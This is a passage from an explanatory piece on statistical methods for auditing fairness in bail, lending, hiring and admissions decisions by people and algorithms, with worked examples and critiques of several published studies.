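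Greater accuracy might be a reason to accept a larger gap, but these figures offer little evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. The judges' releases led to misconduct in 21.8% of all cases, and the estimates of s imply 21.9% for the algorithm. Other ways of drawing the curve imply 20.4% or 18.6%, so the algorithm may be somewhat better.

This result may not hold for other algorithms. A simpler model, based on a risk tool that several US states use, had a gap of 6.7 points. A 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that algorithms could reduce racial disparities in bail decisions and make better predictions than judges.

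Without the correction for detained defendants, the algorithm's gap was slightly smaller. When Arnold and colleagues measured it only among released defendants, it was 1.2 points lower, a difference of borderline statistical significance. One likely reason the difference was small is that the judges released 73% of defendants, so most outcomes were recorded. A lender that refuses most applicants has far fewer recorded outcomes, so its auditor can't assume the correction would be small. The judges' own gap can't be measured without the correction, because they released everyone in the released-only sample.

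### How firm the estimates are

The size of Δ depends only slightly on the curve. A straight line and a quadratic curve both give 5.4 points for the judges. For the algorithm, the straight line gives 8.6 points and the quadratic curve gives 8.0, so the algorithm has the larger gap with either curve.

The split between defendants with and without misconduct potential is much less certain. With a straight line, the judges' gap is 6.6 points among defendants without misconduct potential and 3.3 among those with it. With the preferred curve, the gaps are 2.7 and 6.6 points, respectively. The algorithm's gap among defendants without misconduct potential is about 7.5 points with the straight line and 2.5 with the curve. A higher estimate of Black defendants' misconduct potential raises their t and lowers their e, so the two errors partly cancel in Δ. The results are therefore much less reliable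 for someone who cares only about defendants who deserve release than for someone who cares about the total.

An auditor can also avoid extending the curve all the way to a 100% release rate. Judges who release 90% of defendants leave only a tenth with unknown outcomes. For each race, Arnold and colleagues assumed first that none of that tenth would commit misconduct and then that all of them would. The judges' gap stayed between 3.5 and 7.3 points. With judges who release 80%, the range was 2.1 to 9.2 points, and Black defendants were at a disadvantage throughout both ranges.

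The audit is weaker where it relies on recorded misconduct. If police are quicker to rearrest Black defendants who commit a new crime, the estimate of Black misconduct potential is too high, and the judges' true gap is larger than 4.2 points. Missed court dates depend less on the police, and they are the only risk New York law allows judges to consider when setting bail. The gap is 5.1 points when only missed court dates count as misconduct.

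Δ also doesn't identify a motive, because it combines animus, statistical discrimination and the effect of neutral rules that burden one group more. Arnold and colleagues separated these with a more elaborate model and found signs of both racial bias and statistical discrimination. In that model, the judges' gap was 4.7 points, and borderline white defendants committed misconduct more often than borderline Black defendants (65% versus 58%). If the judges had released more Black defendants until those two rates matched, the gap would have become 4.2 points in the other direction. Here the marginal outcome test conflicts with Δ, much as it does with separation.

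### Removing the disparity from the inputs

An algorithm that doesn't use race can still produce a racial gap if its inputs differ between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) removes those differences before fitting the model.

They work with linear scores, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. For such a score,

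gap in scores = sum over inputs of (weight × difference in the input at equal misconduct potential)

Suppose a prior felony conviction adds 10 points to a defendant's risk score and, among defendants with the same misconduct potential, the share with such a conviction is 5 percentage points higher for Black defendants, perhaps because police and prosecutors treated them more harshly in the past. This input adds 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 points to the gap. To remove that contribution, the researchers subtract 0.05 from the input for every Black defendant, so that a conviction counts as 0.95 and no conviction as −0.05. They adjust every other input in the same way and fit the model again. Finding the differences requires outcomes for detained defendants, so they extrapolate across judges as before.

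In New York, a conventional model with 12 inputs gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The adjusted model eliminated that difference and reduced the mean squared error of the predictions by 12.1%. The gain in accuracy came from correcting for the detained defendants, which on its own reduced the error by about 12.5%. Arnold and colleagues call the overall result a rare "free lunch", but removing the disparity slightly reduced accuracy. Equal average scores don't guarantee equal release rates once a court applies a cutoff, although the remaining gaps were relatively small.

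The adjusted model gives two defendants with identical files different scores if one is Black and the other white, which may count as disparate treatment. But leaving the inputs alone may expose the model's user to a claim of disparate impact. The researchers say current case law doesn't resolve this conflict.

An auditor can't subtract 0.05 from what a judge reads in a file, so the nearest equivalent is to constrain the judge's decisions. The 2022 study simulated doing this with release quotas for each race. In the simulation, applying quotas only to the fifth of judges with the largest estimated gaps reduced the average gap by 36%, and applying them to every judge practically eliminated it. Quotas use race at least as openly as the adjusted inputs do.

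### What a lender or employer would need

Arnold and colleagues suggest that the method could work for loan officers and employers, among others, provided that cases are assigned to decision-makers effectively at random and that the decision-makers' objective is known and well measured among the people they select.

A bank could meet the first requirement by assigning applications to underwriters in turn, so long as it doesn't send the difficult ones to the most experienced underwriters. The second requirement is easier to meet with loan repayment than with managers' ratings of job performance. But even repayment may be the wrong outcome to use if the bank's goal is profit, because a borrower who misses a few payments can still be profitable. The bank could instead use the profit on each loan, since the method also works for outcomes with more than two values.

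The method also needs a lot of data and some decision-makers who say yes to nearly everyone. The New York judges heard about 2,200 cases each on average, and the estimate of 4.2 points still has a standard error of 0.6. Suppose an employer's most lenient recruiter hires 10% of applicants, and 80% of those hired do well. The share of all applicants who would do well could then be anything from 8% to 98%, and any curve extended from a 10% hiring rate to 100% would be mostly guesswork. The method would work better at an earlier stage of hiring, such as choosing who takes a skills test, if some recruiters let nearly every applicant take it. The outcome would then be whether the applicant passed.

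A bank that has already replaced its underwriters with one model could use the underwriters' old files, if its applicants haven't changed much since. Arnold and colleagues note that an audit can also use other chance events, such as a change in policy or prices whose timing was unrelated to the applicants.

### Approving some applicants at random

The most direct way to learn what refused applicants would have done is to approve some of them. Arnold and colleagues describe the ideal experiment as one in which the decision-maker approves everyone in a randomly selected group.

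A larger lender with the same proportions as the one in the example could approve 200 randomly chosen applicants from group 1 whom it would otherwise have refused. If 55 of them repay, the 95% interval for the share of refused applicants who would have repaid is roughly 21% to 34%. The lender's t for group 1 must then be between about 76% and 84%, whereas from the files alone it could be anywhere from 52% to 100%. The other 145 applicants would default, which would hurt them as well as the bank. A court that ran a similar experiment by releasing defendants at random would put the public at risk.

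A lender can reduce the cost by giving weak applicants a small chance of approval instead of choosing evenly among them. The auditor then has to weight the results, so that an applicant who had a 10% chance of approval and got a loan also represents nine similar applicants who were refused. Weighting can't account for applicants who had no chance of approval, and very small chances make the estimate unstable.

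Weighting is also safer for a model than for a person. A bank knows each applicant's exact chance of approval under its model. For an underwriter's past decisions, the auditor has to estimate that chance from the file, which assumes that the underwriter had no private information about who would repay.

### Bounds

An auditor who can't experiment can state an assumption about the refused applicants and report the range of results it allows. For the example lender, a mild assumption is that refused applicants would have repaid no more often than approved ones from the same group. This raises the lowest possible t from 52% to 56% for group 1 and from 36% to 44% for group 2. A stronger assumption, that they would have repaid at most half as often, raises the minimums to 72% and 61%. Both ranges still extend to 100%, so the auditor can't tell whether separation holds or which group is worse off.

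Bounds are more informative when the decision-maker approves most people, but even in New York they are too wide to rule out a gap of zero without random assignment. The overall release and misconduct rates allow Black defendants' misconduct potential to be anywhere from 23.1% to 53.6%. With white defendants' potential at its estimated 34.6%, the judges' gap would disappear if the Black figure were 51.6%. That is unlikely, because the difference of 17 points would be almost twice the estimated one, but the totals alone don't exclude it. Judges who release 80% or 90% of defendants give much tighter ranges, but those ranges depend on random assignment.

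### Filling in the missing outcomes

A third option is to train a model on approved applicants, have it predict whether each refused applicant would have repaid, and treat the predictions as real outcomes. Statisticians call this imputation. Valdrighi and colleagues show how it can mislead even when the predictions are equally wrong for both groups. For each group,

measured t = true t × (1 − refusal rate × prediction error / imputed base rate)

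The prediction error is how much the model overstates repayment among refused applicants. The imputed base rate is the share of the group that repaid or that the model predicts would have repaid.

The example lender has a true t of 80% for both groups. Suppose the model overestimates refused applicants' chances of repaying by 10 percentage points in each group. It then predicts 44 too many repayers among the 440 applicants refused in group 1, and 56 too many among the 560 refused in group 2.

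| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid loans on record | 480 | 320 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 120 | 80 |
| Imaginary repayers added by the model | 44 | 56 |
| Total repayers after imputation | 644 | 456 |
| Measured t | 74.5% | 70.2% |

The auditor finds a gap of more than 4 points where none exists. Group 2 has more refusals and fewer people who would actually repay, so the same error distorts its figure more. Other errors could hide a real gap. A bank that adjusted its decisions until the measured gap closed might be exploiting the model's mistakes without treating anyone more fairly.

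Valdrighi and colleagues also derive conditions under which imputation is safe. A simpler criterion compares how often each group's decisions turn out to be correct. To keep the true gap on this criterion to at most 4 points, a bank has to keep both the measured gap and the distortion from imputation below 2 points. The limits for gaps in t are stricter, and they tighten as the distortion grows.

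The distortion depends on refused applicants' outcomes, so the bank can't observe it. The researchers estimate an upper limit for it from people accepted under earlier versions of the decision rule, weighted to resemble those refused now. Their method rewards the decision-maker for accepting a wider variety of applicants, which makes the limit more reliable. In partly simulated settings, it produced decisions about as fair as those of a system with access to every outcome. Like other weighting methods, it assumes that decisions depend only on recorded features, so it suits a bank's model better than the bank's underwriters.

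## How can decisions be compared when no correct answer is on record?

A bank eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid, but a university never learns how a doctoral applicant it rejected would have done. Even for the students it admits, people may disagree about what counts as success. In such cases, an auditor can either compare decision-makers with each other, which requires no correct answers, or pay experts to work out the correct answers for a few hundred cases and extrapolate from those.

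### Two underwriters, one set of applicants

Suppose two underwriters, Ann and Ben, have each decided the same 2,000 applications. An auditor might treat Ann's decisions as correct and test Ben's for separation, but swapping the two could change the result.

The table for the lender with two groups of applicants shows why, if we read the lender's decisions as Ann's and "would repay" and "would default" as Ben's yes and no. In both groups, Ann approves 80% of the people Ben approved and 20% of the people he refused, so she satisfies separation when Ben is the standard. When Ann is the standard, Ben approves 86% of the people she approved in group 1 but 73% in group 2, so he violates separation.

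Yu and colleagues proposed differential parity, in a paper whose journal version appeared in May 2026, to treat both sides alike. Write R₀(x) and R₁(x) for the ratings or decisions that two decision-makers give case x. They satisfy differential parity if

R₀(x) − R₁(x) is independent of A(x)

One of them may be stricter than the other, so long as the difference between them has nothing to do with the applicant's group.

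In the researchers' example, recruiter 0 rates every woman one point higher than recruiter 1 does, and every man two points lower. Recruiter 0 therefore favours women by three points relative to recruiter 1 or, equivalently, recruiter 1 favours men by three points relative to recruiter 0. Either of them could be fair, or both could be biased in opposite directions.

Real ratings are less regular, so Yu and colleagues calculate two scores. Let Δ be the average difference within a group, s the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of cases:

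DPt = (Δ for women − Δ for men) / √(s² / n for women + s² / n for men)

DPd = (Δ for women − Δ for men) / pooled standard deviation

DPt, which is unrelated to t (the share of would-be repayers approved), measures whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. It usually is if DPt is above about 2 or below about -2. DPd measures the size of the gap in standard deviations. If the recruiters had rated 50 women and 50 men, with the same average differences and a standard deviation of 2 in each group, DPt would be 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 and DPd would be 1.5. The researchers report a relative bias only if the gap is statistically significant and DPd is at least 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect.

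For yes-or-no decisions, the average difference is the difference in selection rates. Ann approves 56% of group 1 and 44% of group 2, while Ben approves 60% and 40%. Ann's gap is 12 points and Ben's is 20, so Ann favours group 2 by 8 points relative to Ben. DPt is about 4.0, far beyond what chance would explain, but DPd is only 0.18, so the researchers' rule would report no relative bias. A bank might well care about an 8-point difference, so it should choose its own cutoff before the audit.

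### What the scores miss

Two sets of decisions can satisfy differential parity even when both are biased. Two underwriters who are equally hard on group 2 satisfy it, and so does a model that exactly copies a biased loan officer. Yu and colleagues warn that a company could choose biased decisions as its reference and then present agreement with them as proof of fairness. They also see an advantage in leaving the choice of reference open, since a college that ignores race and one that admits equal shares of each group could each test its decisions against its own reference set.

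The scores DPt and DPd are also weaker than the definition of differential parity. They compare only average differences, while the definition requires the whole distribution of differences to be the same in both groups. Suppose an expert panel and an underwriter assess 100 applicants from each group, and the panel approves 50 in each. In group 1, the underwriter agrees with the panel every time. In group 2, she refuses 20 people the panel approved and approves 20 it refused. Her decisions differ from the panel's by zero on average in both groups, so both scores are zero. Yet she approved everyone the panel approved in group 1 and only 60% of those it approved in group 2.

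An auditor can catch this by also comparing how often the two sides disagree in each group, which here is 0% in group 1 and 40% in group 2. She could test for separation too, because a trusted panel's decisions can reasonably serve as the standard.

### When the two saw different cases

At most institutions, only one person decides each application. If Ann and Ben had decided separate piles, the auditor could still compare Ann's 12-point gap with Ben's 20-point gap. Yu and colleagues call equality between such gaps relative statistical parity. The estimated difference is still 8 points, but it is less certain because Ann's applicants may have differed from Ben's. With 1,000 applicants per group in each pile, the test statistic falls from 4.0 to about 2.6.

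The comparison can also mislead if the decision-makers' cases differ systematically. Yu and colleagues make this objection to a 2010 study by Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers, which concluded that white basketball referees called more extra fouls on Black players than Black referees did. The referees worked different games, and Black players may have happened to commit more fouls in some of them. The objection is weaker when cases are assigned at random.

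To connect the two piles, the researchers instead train a model on recruiter 0's cases to predict recruiter 0's ratings, then use it to rate recruiter 1's cases. In the simplest version, the auditor treats the model's ratings as if recruiter 0 had given them. Yu and colleagues call this the unbiased bridge because it assumes that the model adds no bias.

That assumption often fails, since models tend to smooth out a person's preferences. The "biased bridge" therefore subtracts the model's own error:

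R₀ − R₁ = (model − R₁) − (model − R₀)

The auditor averages the first bracket over recruiter 1's cases and the second over recruiter 0's, separately for each group. In this example, the model has picked up only part of recruiter 0's preference for women:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Model minus recruiter 1, on recruiter 1's cases | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| Model minus recruiter 0, on recruiter 0's cases | −0.4 | +0.8 |
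| Estimated difference between the recruiters | +1.0 | −2.0 |

The unbiased bridge uses only the top row and finds a gap of 1.8 points. The biased bridge recovers the full 3 points.

However, the algorithm's measure of the model's error is flawed because it compares the model with recruiter 0 on the same cases the model learned from. A model that memorised those cases would show no error on them, so the middle row would be zero and the biased bridge would give 1.8 points as well. If the model's errors on its training cases were half as large as on new ones, the estimate would be 2.4 points. The auditor can avoid this by training the model on most of recruiter 0's cases, measuring its error on the rest, and rotating until she has held out every case once.

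### Testing the bridge on faces

Yu and colleagues needed a dataset in which many people had rated the same cases. The only public one they found contained 5,500 photographs of faces, each rated for beauty from 1 to 5 by sixty people. The researchers used the ratings of the first three people and the average of all sixty. With the full data, rater 1 favoured women over men relative to raters 2 and 3 and the average, by 0.44 to 0.49 standard deviations. Rater 1 also favoured white faces over Asian ones relative to rater 2 and the average.

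The researchers then hid half the ratings by splitting the photographs at random and keeping one rater's scores for one half and another rater's for the other. They checked whether each method led to the same conclusion as differential parity on the full data. They did this 20 times for each comparison.

| | False alarms | Missed biases |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased bridge | 15.5% | 9.0% |
| Biased bridge | 9.5% | 7.5% |
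| Relative statistical parity | 0% | 64.0% |

The published false-alarm rate for the biased bridge, 9.5%, seems to be too high, judging by the detailed results. Of the 32 comparisons, ten showed a relative bias in the full data and 22 did not. The biased bridge's false-alarm rates across those 22 add up to 0.95, an average of 4.3%. Dividing by ten instead of 22 gives the published figure.

Some comparisons matched a rater's decisions on one half of the photographs with the same rater's decisions on the other half, so any bias found must be an error. With the unbiased bridge, rater 3's attitude to the sexes appeared to differ between the halves in 30% of splits, compared with 10% with the biased bridge. The correction for the model's error therefore helped, even though the researchers measured that error on training cases.

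The 64% for relative statistical parity is partly due to the cutoff for effect size. Yu and colleagues attribute it to low statistical power, meaning that the test needs more data to detect a real difference. But in the one split for which they give full results, the test found a significant gap in all ten comparisons where it should have. It failed because its effect size was usually below 0.2. Relative statistical parity measures the same gap as differential parity but divides it by the spread of the ratings, which is wider than the spread of the differences between two raters of the same face. As a result, a gap that scores 0.47 in differential parity scores 0.19 in relative statistical parity. An auditor who set a lower cutoff for relative statistical parity would have missed fewer of these biases but might have raised some false alarms.

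### A doctoral admissions committee

The same researchers applied differential parity to admissions for a computing PhD at the Rochester Institute of Technology, where they work. Five committee members rated 148 applicants from 1 to 7 in 2022. Four of them and a new member rated 174 more in 2023. Each member read the whole application and rated it alone, and then the five met to agree on a rating. The data left out race and gender for privacy, so the researchers compared applicants with and without a US degree.

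Yu and colleagues treat the agreed ratings as the truth. Measured against those ratings, rater 4 marked down applicants with US degrees by 0.52 standard deviations in 2022 and 0.45 in 2023. The researchers suggest that a warning after the first year could have prevented the bias in the second.

The 2022 figures are weak grounds for a warning. Rater 4 differed significantly from only one colleague, rater 1, who favoured US degrees relative to all four of the others. Yet rater 1 did not differ significantly from the agreed ratings, and the researchers suggest that rater 1 had persuaded the others. If so, the agreed ratings had moved towards those of the committee's most unusual member, which would make rater 4 look more biased. The evidence was stronger in 2023, after rater 1 had left, because rater 4 differed significantly from three of four colleagues.

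Yu and colleagues used the biased bridge to compare the agreed ratings of 2022 and 2023, training models on 21 recorded facts such as grades and test scores. They found no relative bias between the two years and take this as confirmation that both sets of ratings were of high quality. The finding is better evidence of consistency, because a committee that undervalued foreign degrees equally in both years would also show no relative bias.

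They also conclude that rater 5 became more favourable to US degrees, by 0.38 standard deviations, and that no other rater changed. But the estimates for the other three returning members moved in the same direction, by 0.10 to 0.21, though none of these shifts was significant. The models had no access to the recommendation letters, personal statements and CVs that the members read. If applicants with US degrees had stronger letters in 2023, better applicants would appear in the bridge as a change in the raters. The agreed ratings didn't shift, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

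The bridge's p-values also look too small. A two-sided test should give a p-value near 1 when two sets of ratings don't differ at all, but for the two years' agreed ratings, the estimated difference is 0.00 and the p-value is 0.49. None of the biased bridge's published p-values exceeds 0.5. They appear to be one-sided, in which case an auditor should double them. Doubling would raise the p-value from 0.05 to 0.10 for the comparison between the 2022 consensus and rater 4's 2023 ratings, which the researchers say could have raised an alarm before the 2023 meeting. The difference would then no longer be significant by their own rule.

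### Training a model to stand in for a person

To know who is right, an auditor needs a gold standard for some cases, meaning a trusted judgement of what the correct decision would have been. A panel of senior recruiters with plenty of time could produce one for a few hundred candidates, but the recruiters under audit may never have seen those candidates.

A model that imitates a recruiter can assess candidates in her place. Yu and Xi (2021), in *A Pilot Study on Detecting Unfairness in Human Decisions*, tested an early form of this idea on five datasets whose labels recorded facts, such as a person's income, instead of decisions. They corrupted the training labels to simulate prejudice. In the strongest case, they changed 40% of one group's negative labels to positive and 40% of the other group's positive labels to negative. Models trained on the corrupted labels had clearly different error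 rates across groups when tested on correct labels. But in four of the five datasets, models trained on uncorrupted labels also looked unfair until Yu and Xi reweighted the training data. An imitation can therefore introduce a bias that the person doesn't have.

Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *using machine bias to measure human bias*, developed a way to correct for this. Their target is the gap between groups in t, the share of deserving applicants who get a yes. The method has four steps:

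1. Train one model per underwriter to predict her decisions from the files she has handled.
2. Adjust the model's cutoff in each group until its number of approvals is a fixed multiple, c, of hers.
3. Run the model on the gold-standard cases.
4. Calculate the model's t for each group, take the gap and divide it by c.

With c = 1, the model approves as many people in each group as the underwriter did. Dong and colleagues define c through two measures of how well the model copies her. Recall is the share of her approvals that the model also approves, and precision is the share of the model's approvals that she also approved. Both have the same numerator, the people whom both approve, so

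c = recall / precision = model's approvals / underwriter's approvals

Now consider only deserving applicants. By the same logic, the ratio of the model's approvals to the underwriter's among these people is the model's t divided by hers. If that ratio is also c, then

underwriter's t = model's t / c

and the same holds for the gap between groups. The researchers prove two theorems on this basis. One shows that the models' gaps rank the underwriters correctly from least to most biased, and the other recovers the size of each underwriter's gap.

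### What the theorems assume

The theorems need c to be the same among deserving applicants as across all the underwriter's past cases. The auditor can measure it only across all cases, because she doesn't know which applicants were deserving. Dong and colleagues derive the equality from the assumption that the imitation is correctly specified, meaning it has the right mathematical form for the underwriter's decisions. They take this assumption to imply that once the auditor knows the underwriter's decision, the model's prediction adds no information about the correct answer, and vice versa.

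Both conditions can hold in full only if the model agrees with the underwriter on every case, disagrees with her on every case, or her decisions are unrelated to the correct answers. The estimate can still be right under a weaker condition. When c = 1, it is right if, within each group, the people whom only the underwriter approved are as likely to be deserving as those whom only the model approved.

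Private information violates even this weaker condition. Suppose 100 people from each group apply, 50 in each group are deserving, and the underwriter approves 50 from each. Group 2's applicants tend to have short credit histories, so their files reveal less. The underwriter makes up for this by interviewing them carefully, but the model uses only the files.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
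| Deserving applicants the underwriter approves | 45 | 45 |
| Deserving applicants the model approves | 42 | 30 |
| Underwriter's true t | 90% | 90% |
| Estimate of her t from the model | 84% | 60% |

The auditor would report a 24-point bias against group 2, even though the underwriter treats deserving applicants from both groups equally. The method can also hide a bias. Suppose the files are equally informative for both groups, and decisions based on them alone would find 70% of the deserving applicants in each group. If the underwriter uses the interviews to reach 90% in group 1 but ignores them in group 2, her true gap is 20 points. The model would find 70% in both groups, so the auditor would report no gap.

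More training data doesn't solve this, because no file contains what the underwriters learn in interviews. The bank would have to record that information, or have the underwriters conduct interviews and decide the gold-standard cases themselves, which would make the imitation unnecessary.

### How well the imitation works in simulations

Dong and colleagues tested the method on four public datasets, covering income, credit card default, staff promotion and hospital readmission. The people's characteristics were real, but the researchers simulated the correct answers and the decisions. They labelled either 20% or 30% of each group as deserving and created ten decision-makers who treated women with varying degrees of bias. In one set of simulations, the decision-makers ranked women correctly but held them to a tougher cutoff. In the other, they misread a characteristic such as education when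 judging women, so they also ranked women wrongly.

The researchers compared their method with three others. The first uses the gap in selection rates. The second trains a model on the gold-standard cases, uses it to predict the correct answer for each past case, and compares the decisions with those predictions. The third, Confident Learning, is a technique for finding mislabelled training data, and it assumes that mistakes don't depend on group. With 400 gold-standard cases per group, the average errors across the 16 combinations of dataset, type of bias and share of deserving people were as follows.

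| Method | Average error in the estimated gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of each decision-maker | 2.9 to 8.9 |
| Model trained on the gold standard | 4.5 to 14.1 |
| Selection rates | 12.5 to 24.8 |
| Confident Learning | 18.8 to 25.2 |

The imitation method had a lower average error than the model trained on the gold standard in 62 of 64 comparisons, counting those that used smaller gold standards. In the other two, the difference was not statistically significant. Skipping the cutoff adjustment made the results worse in most cases.

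Two of the competing methods were weak, though. In the simulations with a tougher cutoff for women, the true gaps ran from 5 to 41 points and averaged 23. Confident Learning was off by about 23 points on average, roughly the same error an auditor would have made by assuming that nobody was biased. Selection rates were at a disadvantage because they are on a different scale from t. If only 20% of applicants are deserving, a 23-point gap in t changes the selection rate by less than 5 points. An auditor who knew the base rate could have corrected for much of this.

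A tougher comparison is with an auditor who knew the average gap and assigned it to all ten people, which would have put her off by 10 points. With 400 gold-standard cases per group, the imitation method was more accurate than this in all four datasets. With 100, its errors ranged from 7.1 to 12.9 points, so in the worst case it was less accurate than using the average. Even 400 cases per group may not be enough to distinguish an underwriter with a 5-point gap from one with none.

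The researchers deliberately gave the imitations a different mathematical form from the one that produced the correct answers, and the method still worked. But the simulated decision-makers used only recorded characteristics, so the experiments did not test how well the method works when decision-makers use private information, which is likely to be the more serious problem with real underwriters and recruiters.

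### Can a consensus serve as the gold standard?

Convening an expert panel is expensive, so an institution may instead use the majority view of its own staff. This works if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of five underwriters refuses 30% of deserving applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the majority refuses only about 16% of those applicants. But if all five distrust foreign degrees and refuse the same people, the majority still refuses 30% of them, and the underwriters' agreement makes the error harder to notice.

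Dong and colleagues reject pooled decisions as a gold standard because, they argue, people from the same society may share its stereotypes. They prefer panels whose members have more expertise, more time and a better process for deliberating. Yu and colleagues also point out that strong agreement among raters doesn't make their decisions fair, yet they use the admissions committee's consensus as the truth.

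Disagreement among raters is itself useful evidence. *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning based automated hiring* (Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues, 2022) found that assessors of job candidates can differ systematically, and that a hiring model can correct for some of these differences if its developers measure them during training. But this kind of correction can't remove a bias that all the assessors share.

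An expert panel may also judge something other than what the institution cares about. For example, a panel that reads only files might prefer good writers to candidates who would do the job well. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan (2023) identifies five sources of bias that can make a recorded label differ from the outcome it is supposed to represent, and finds that few experiments on human and algorithmic decision-making examine them.

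Panels may find it easier to choose the better of two applicants than to judge each one alone. *Comparative Separation* (2026) presents a test based on such choices and proves that, for yes-or-no decisions, the test is equivalent to testing for separation. Detecting a given difference equally reliably takes twice as many paired choices as individual judgments, so the test saves effort only if choosing between two applicants takes less than half the effort of judging one.

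### Choosing a method

| Method | What the auditor needs | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Differential parity | Two sets of decisions on the same cases | Which decision-maker favours a group relative to the other |
| Relative statistical parity | Decisions on separate but comparable sets of cases | The same, with less certainty |
| Biased bridge | Separate but comparable sets of cases, and a file for each case | The same, if the model's errors carry over from one set to the other |
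| Imitation with a gold standard | One person's past decisions, with files, and a few hundred cases with trusted answers | How much more often the person approves one group's deserving applicants |

Auditing a model is simpler than auditing a person because the auditor can run a credit model or a language model directly on the gold-standard cases, without an imitation. She can also run it on every file an underwriter has decided, and so compare the two on the same files without a bridge. Some of the difference between their decisions could still come from information the underwriter had that wasn't in the file.

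The two approaches also work well together. Ann and Ben disagree about 200 applicants in each group and agree about the other 800. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements can show which of them is right more often. The bank could therefore ask its panel to judge just the 400 applicants they disagree about instead of all 2,000.

In group 2, Ann approved 120 people whom Ben rejected, and Ben approved 80 whom Ann rejected. Suppose the panel finds that 90 of Ann's 120 and 40 of Ben's 80 deserved a loan. Ann then approved 50 more deserving applicants than Ben and ten fewer undeserving ones. Differential parity can show only that she was more favourable to group 2 than he was. The auditor can use the panel's answers to add that Ann was right in 130 of their 200 disagreements about that group.

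## What do lending records show about underwriters and automated systems?

In US mortgage lending, a program and a person routinely assess the same application. The lender enters the application into an automated underwriting system, usually one run by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), government-backed bodies that buy or insure a large share of home loans. The system recommends for or against approval and is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. An underwriter at the lender then makes the final decision, which may differ from the system's recommendation.

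### Two decisions on nine million applications

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, compared underwriters' decisions with automated recommendations on 8.98 million applications from 2018 and 2019. They used the confidential version of the records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Since 2018 these records have included credit scores and the automated recommendation. The sample covers 30-year fixed-rate loans and excludes the very largest loans, as well as applications that the borrower withdrew or left incomplete.

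Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The automated systems withheld a recommendation from 14% and 5%. A lender that simply followed the system would therefore have approved more people of both races, but the gap would have stayed at about nine points. (Some of those extra approvals would have fallen through later, for instance when the lender couldn't verify an income.)

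The researchers then compared applicants with similar files. The recorded factors in the table are credit score, loan size relative to property value, debt payments relative to income, income, loan amount, whether there was a co-applicant, county, month and lender.

| Extra denials relative to white applicants, in percentage points | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders, no adjustment | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
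| Lenders, same automated recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Lenders, same recommendation and recorded factors | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Automated systems, no adjustment | 8.5 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Automated systems, same recorded factors | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Most of the gap in denial rates between Black and white applicants disappears among applicants with comparable files. The gap between Asian and white applicants grows slightly, because lenders deny Asian applicants more often even though their average credit scores are higher.

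The remaining gap appears in both kinds of override. Lenders were more likely to deny a Black applicant than a comparable white one, by 1.8 percentage points when the system recommended approval and by 3.0 points when it didn't. A study of Boston lenders in the early 1990s by Alicia Munnell and colleagues, which also used detailed loan files, found a remaining gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the decline since then to better compliance with fair-lending law.

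### What the automated system reveals about missing data

The bottom row of the table helps to interpret the remaining 2 points. The systems aren't given an applicant's race, yet they recommended Black applicants 1.5 points less often than white applicants with the same recorded factors. They must have used information the researchers couldn't see, such as savings or details of credit history.

The 2.0-point figure already compares people with the same recommendation, so subtracting 1.5 from it to put disparate treatment at half a point would be wrong. But a recommendation is only a yes or a no, so two applicants who both got a yes may have very different savings. A lender with a stricter savings rule than the system's would refuse only one of them.

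To find out whether such rules explain the gap, the researchers measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with white applicants, given their recorded factors. Stricter lenders had larger racial gaps, with a correlation of 0.5 for the Hispanic gap, 0.63 for the Black gap, and 0.65 for the Asian gap. The gap between Black and white applicants was 0.7 points among the least strict third of lenders and 3.8 among the strictest third. The strict lenders didn't seem to attract riskier applicants. Their loans also went bad less often, even after adjustment for recorded risk, which suggests that they were screening for real risk that the recorded factors missed.

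Bhutta and colleagues conclude that the remaining gaps overstate disparate treatment, and they kept that conclusion when the *Journal of Finance* published the study in 2025. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because prejudice could also produce it. Suppose two lenders each require a credit score 10 points higher from group 2. If few applicants score near the lenient lender's cutoff and many score near the strict lender's, the strict lender will show a larger gap even though both apply the same double standard.

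The automated systems also explain little of the Hispanic and Asian gaps in denials, since they treated those applicants almost the same as white applicants with similar files. Lenders often attributed these extra denials to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. Those reasons may be accurate, but the denials could still be unfair if loan officers give some applicants less help with the paperwork. In a survey of people who got mortgages, 21% of all borrowers had redone paperwork because of processing delays, and Black borrowers were 9.6 percentage points more likely to have done so than comparable white borrowers. An underwriter can't correct for poor service earlier in the process just by ignoring race.

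### A second reading of the same records

Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, used the same records for the same years and drew a less reassuring conclusion. They adjusted for credit score, loan-to-value ratio, debt-to-income ratio and, in one version, the lender. Among 4.1 million applications for standard home-purchase loans, lenders denied Black applicants 8.4 percentage points more often than white applicants before any adjustment and 2.7 points more often after all of them. Lenders denied 5.3% of white applicants, so the adjusted gap means denial was about 50% more likely for Black applicants.

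The measured gap also depends on how an auditor models each factor. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev found a gap of 4.8 percentage points when they assumed that each point of credit score changed the chance of denial by the same amount, and made the same assumption about the two ratios. When they sorted applicants into narrow bands instead, the gap was 3.2 percentage points. Bands fit better because lending rules have thresholds. For example, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required a credit score of at least 620, and denials jump when debt payments exceed half of income.

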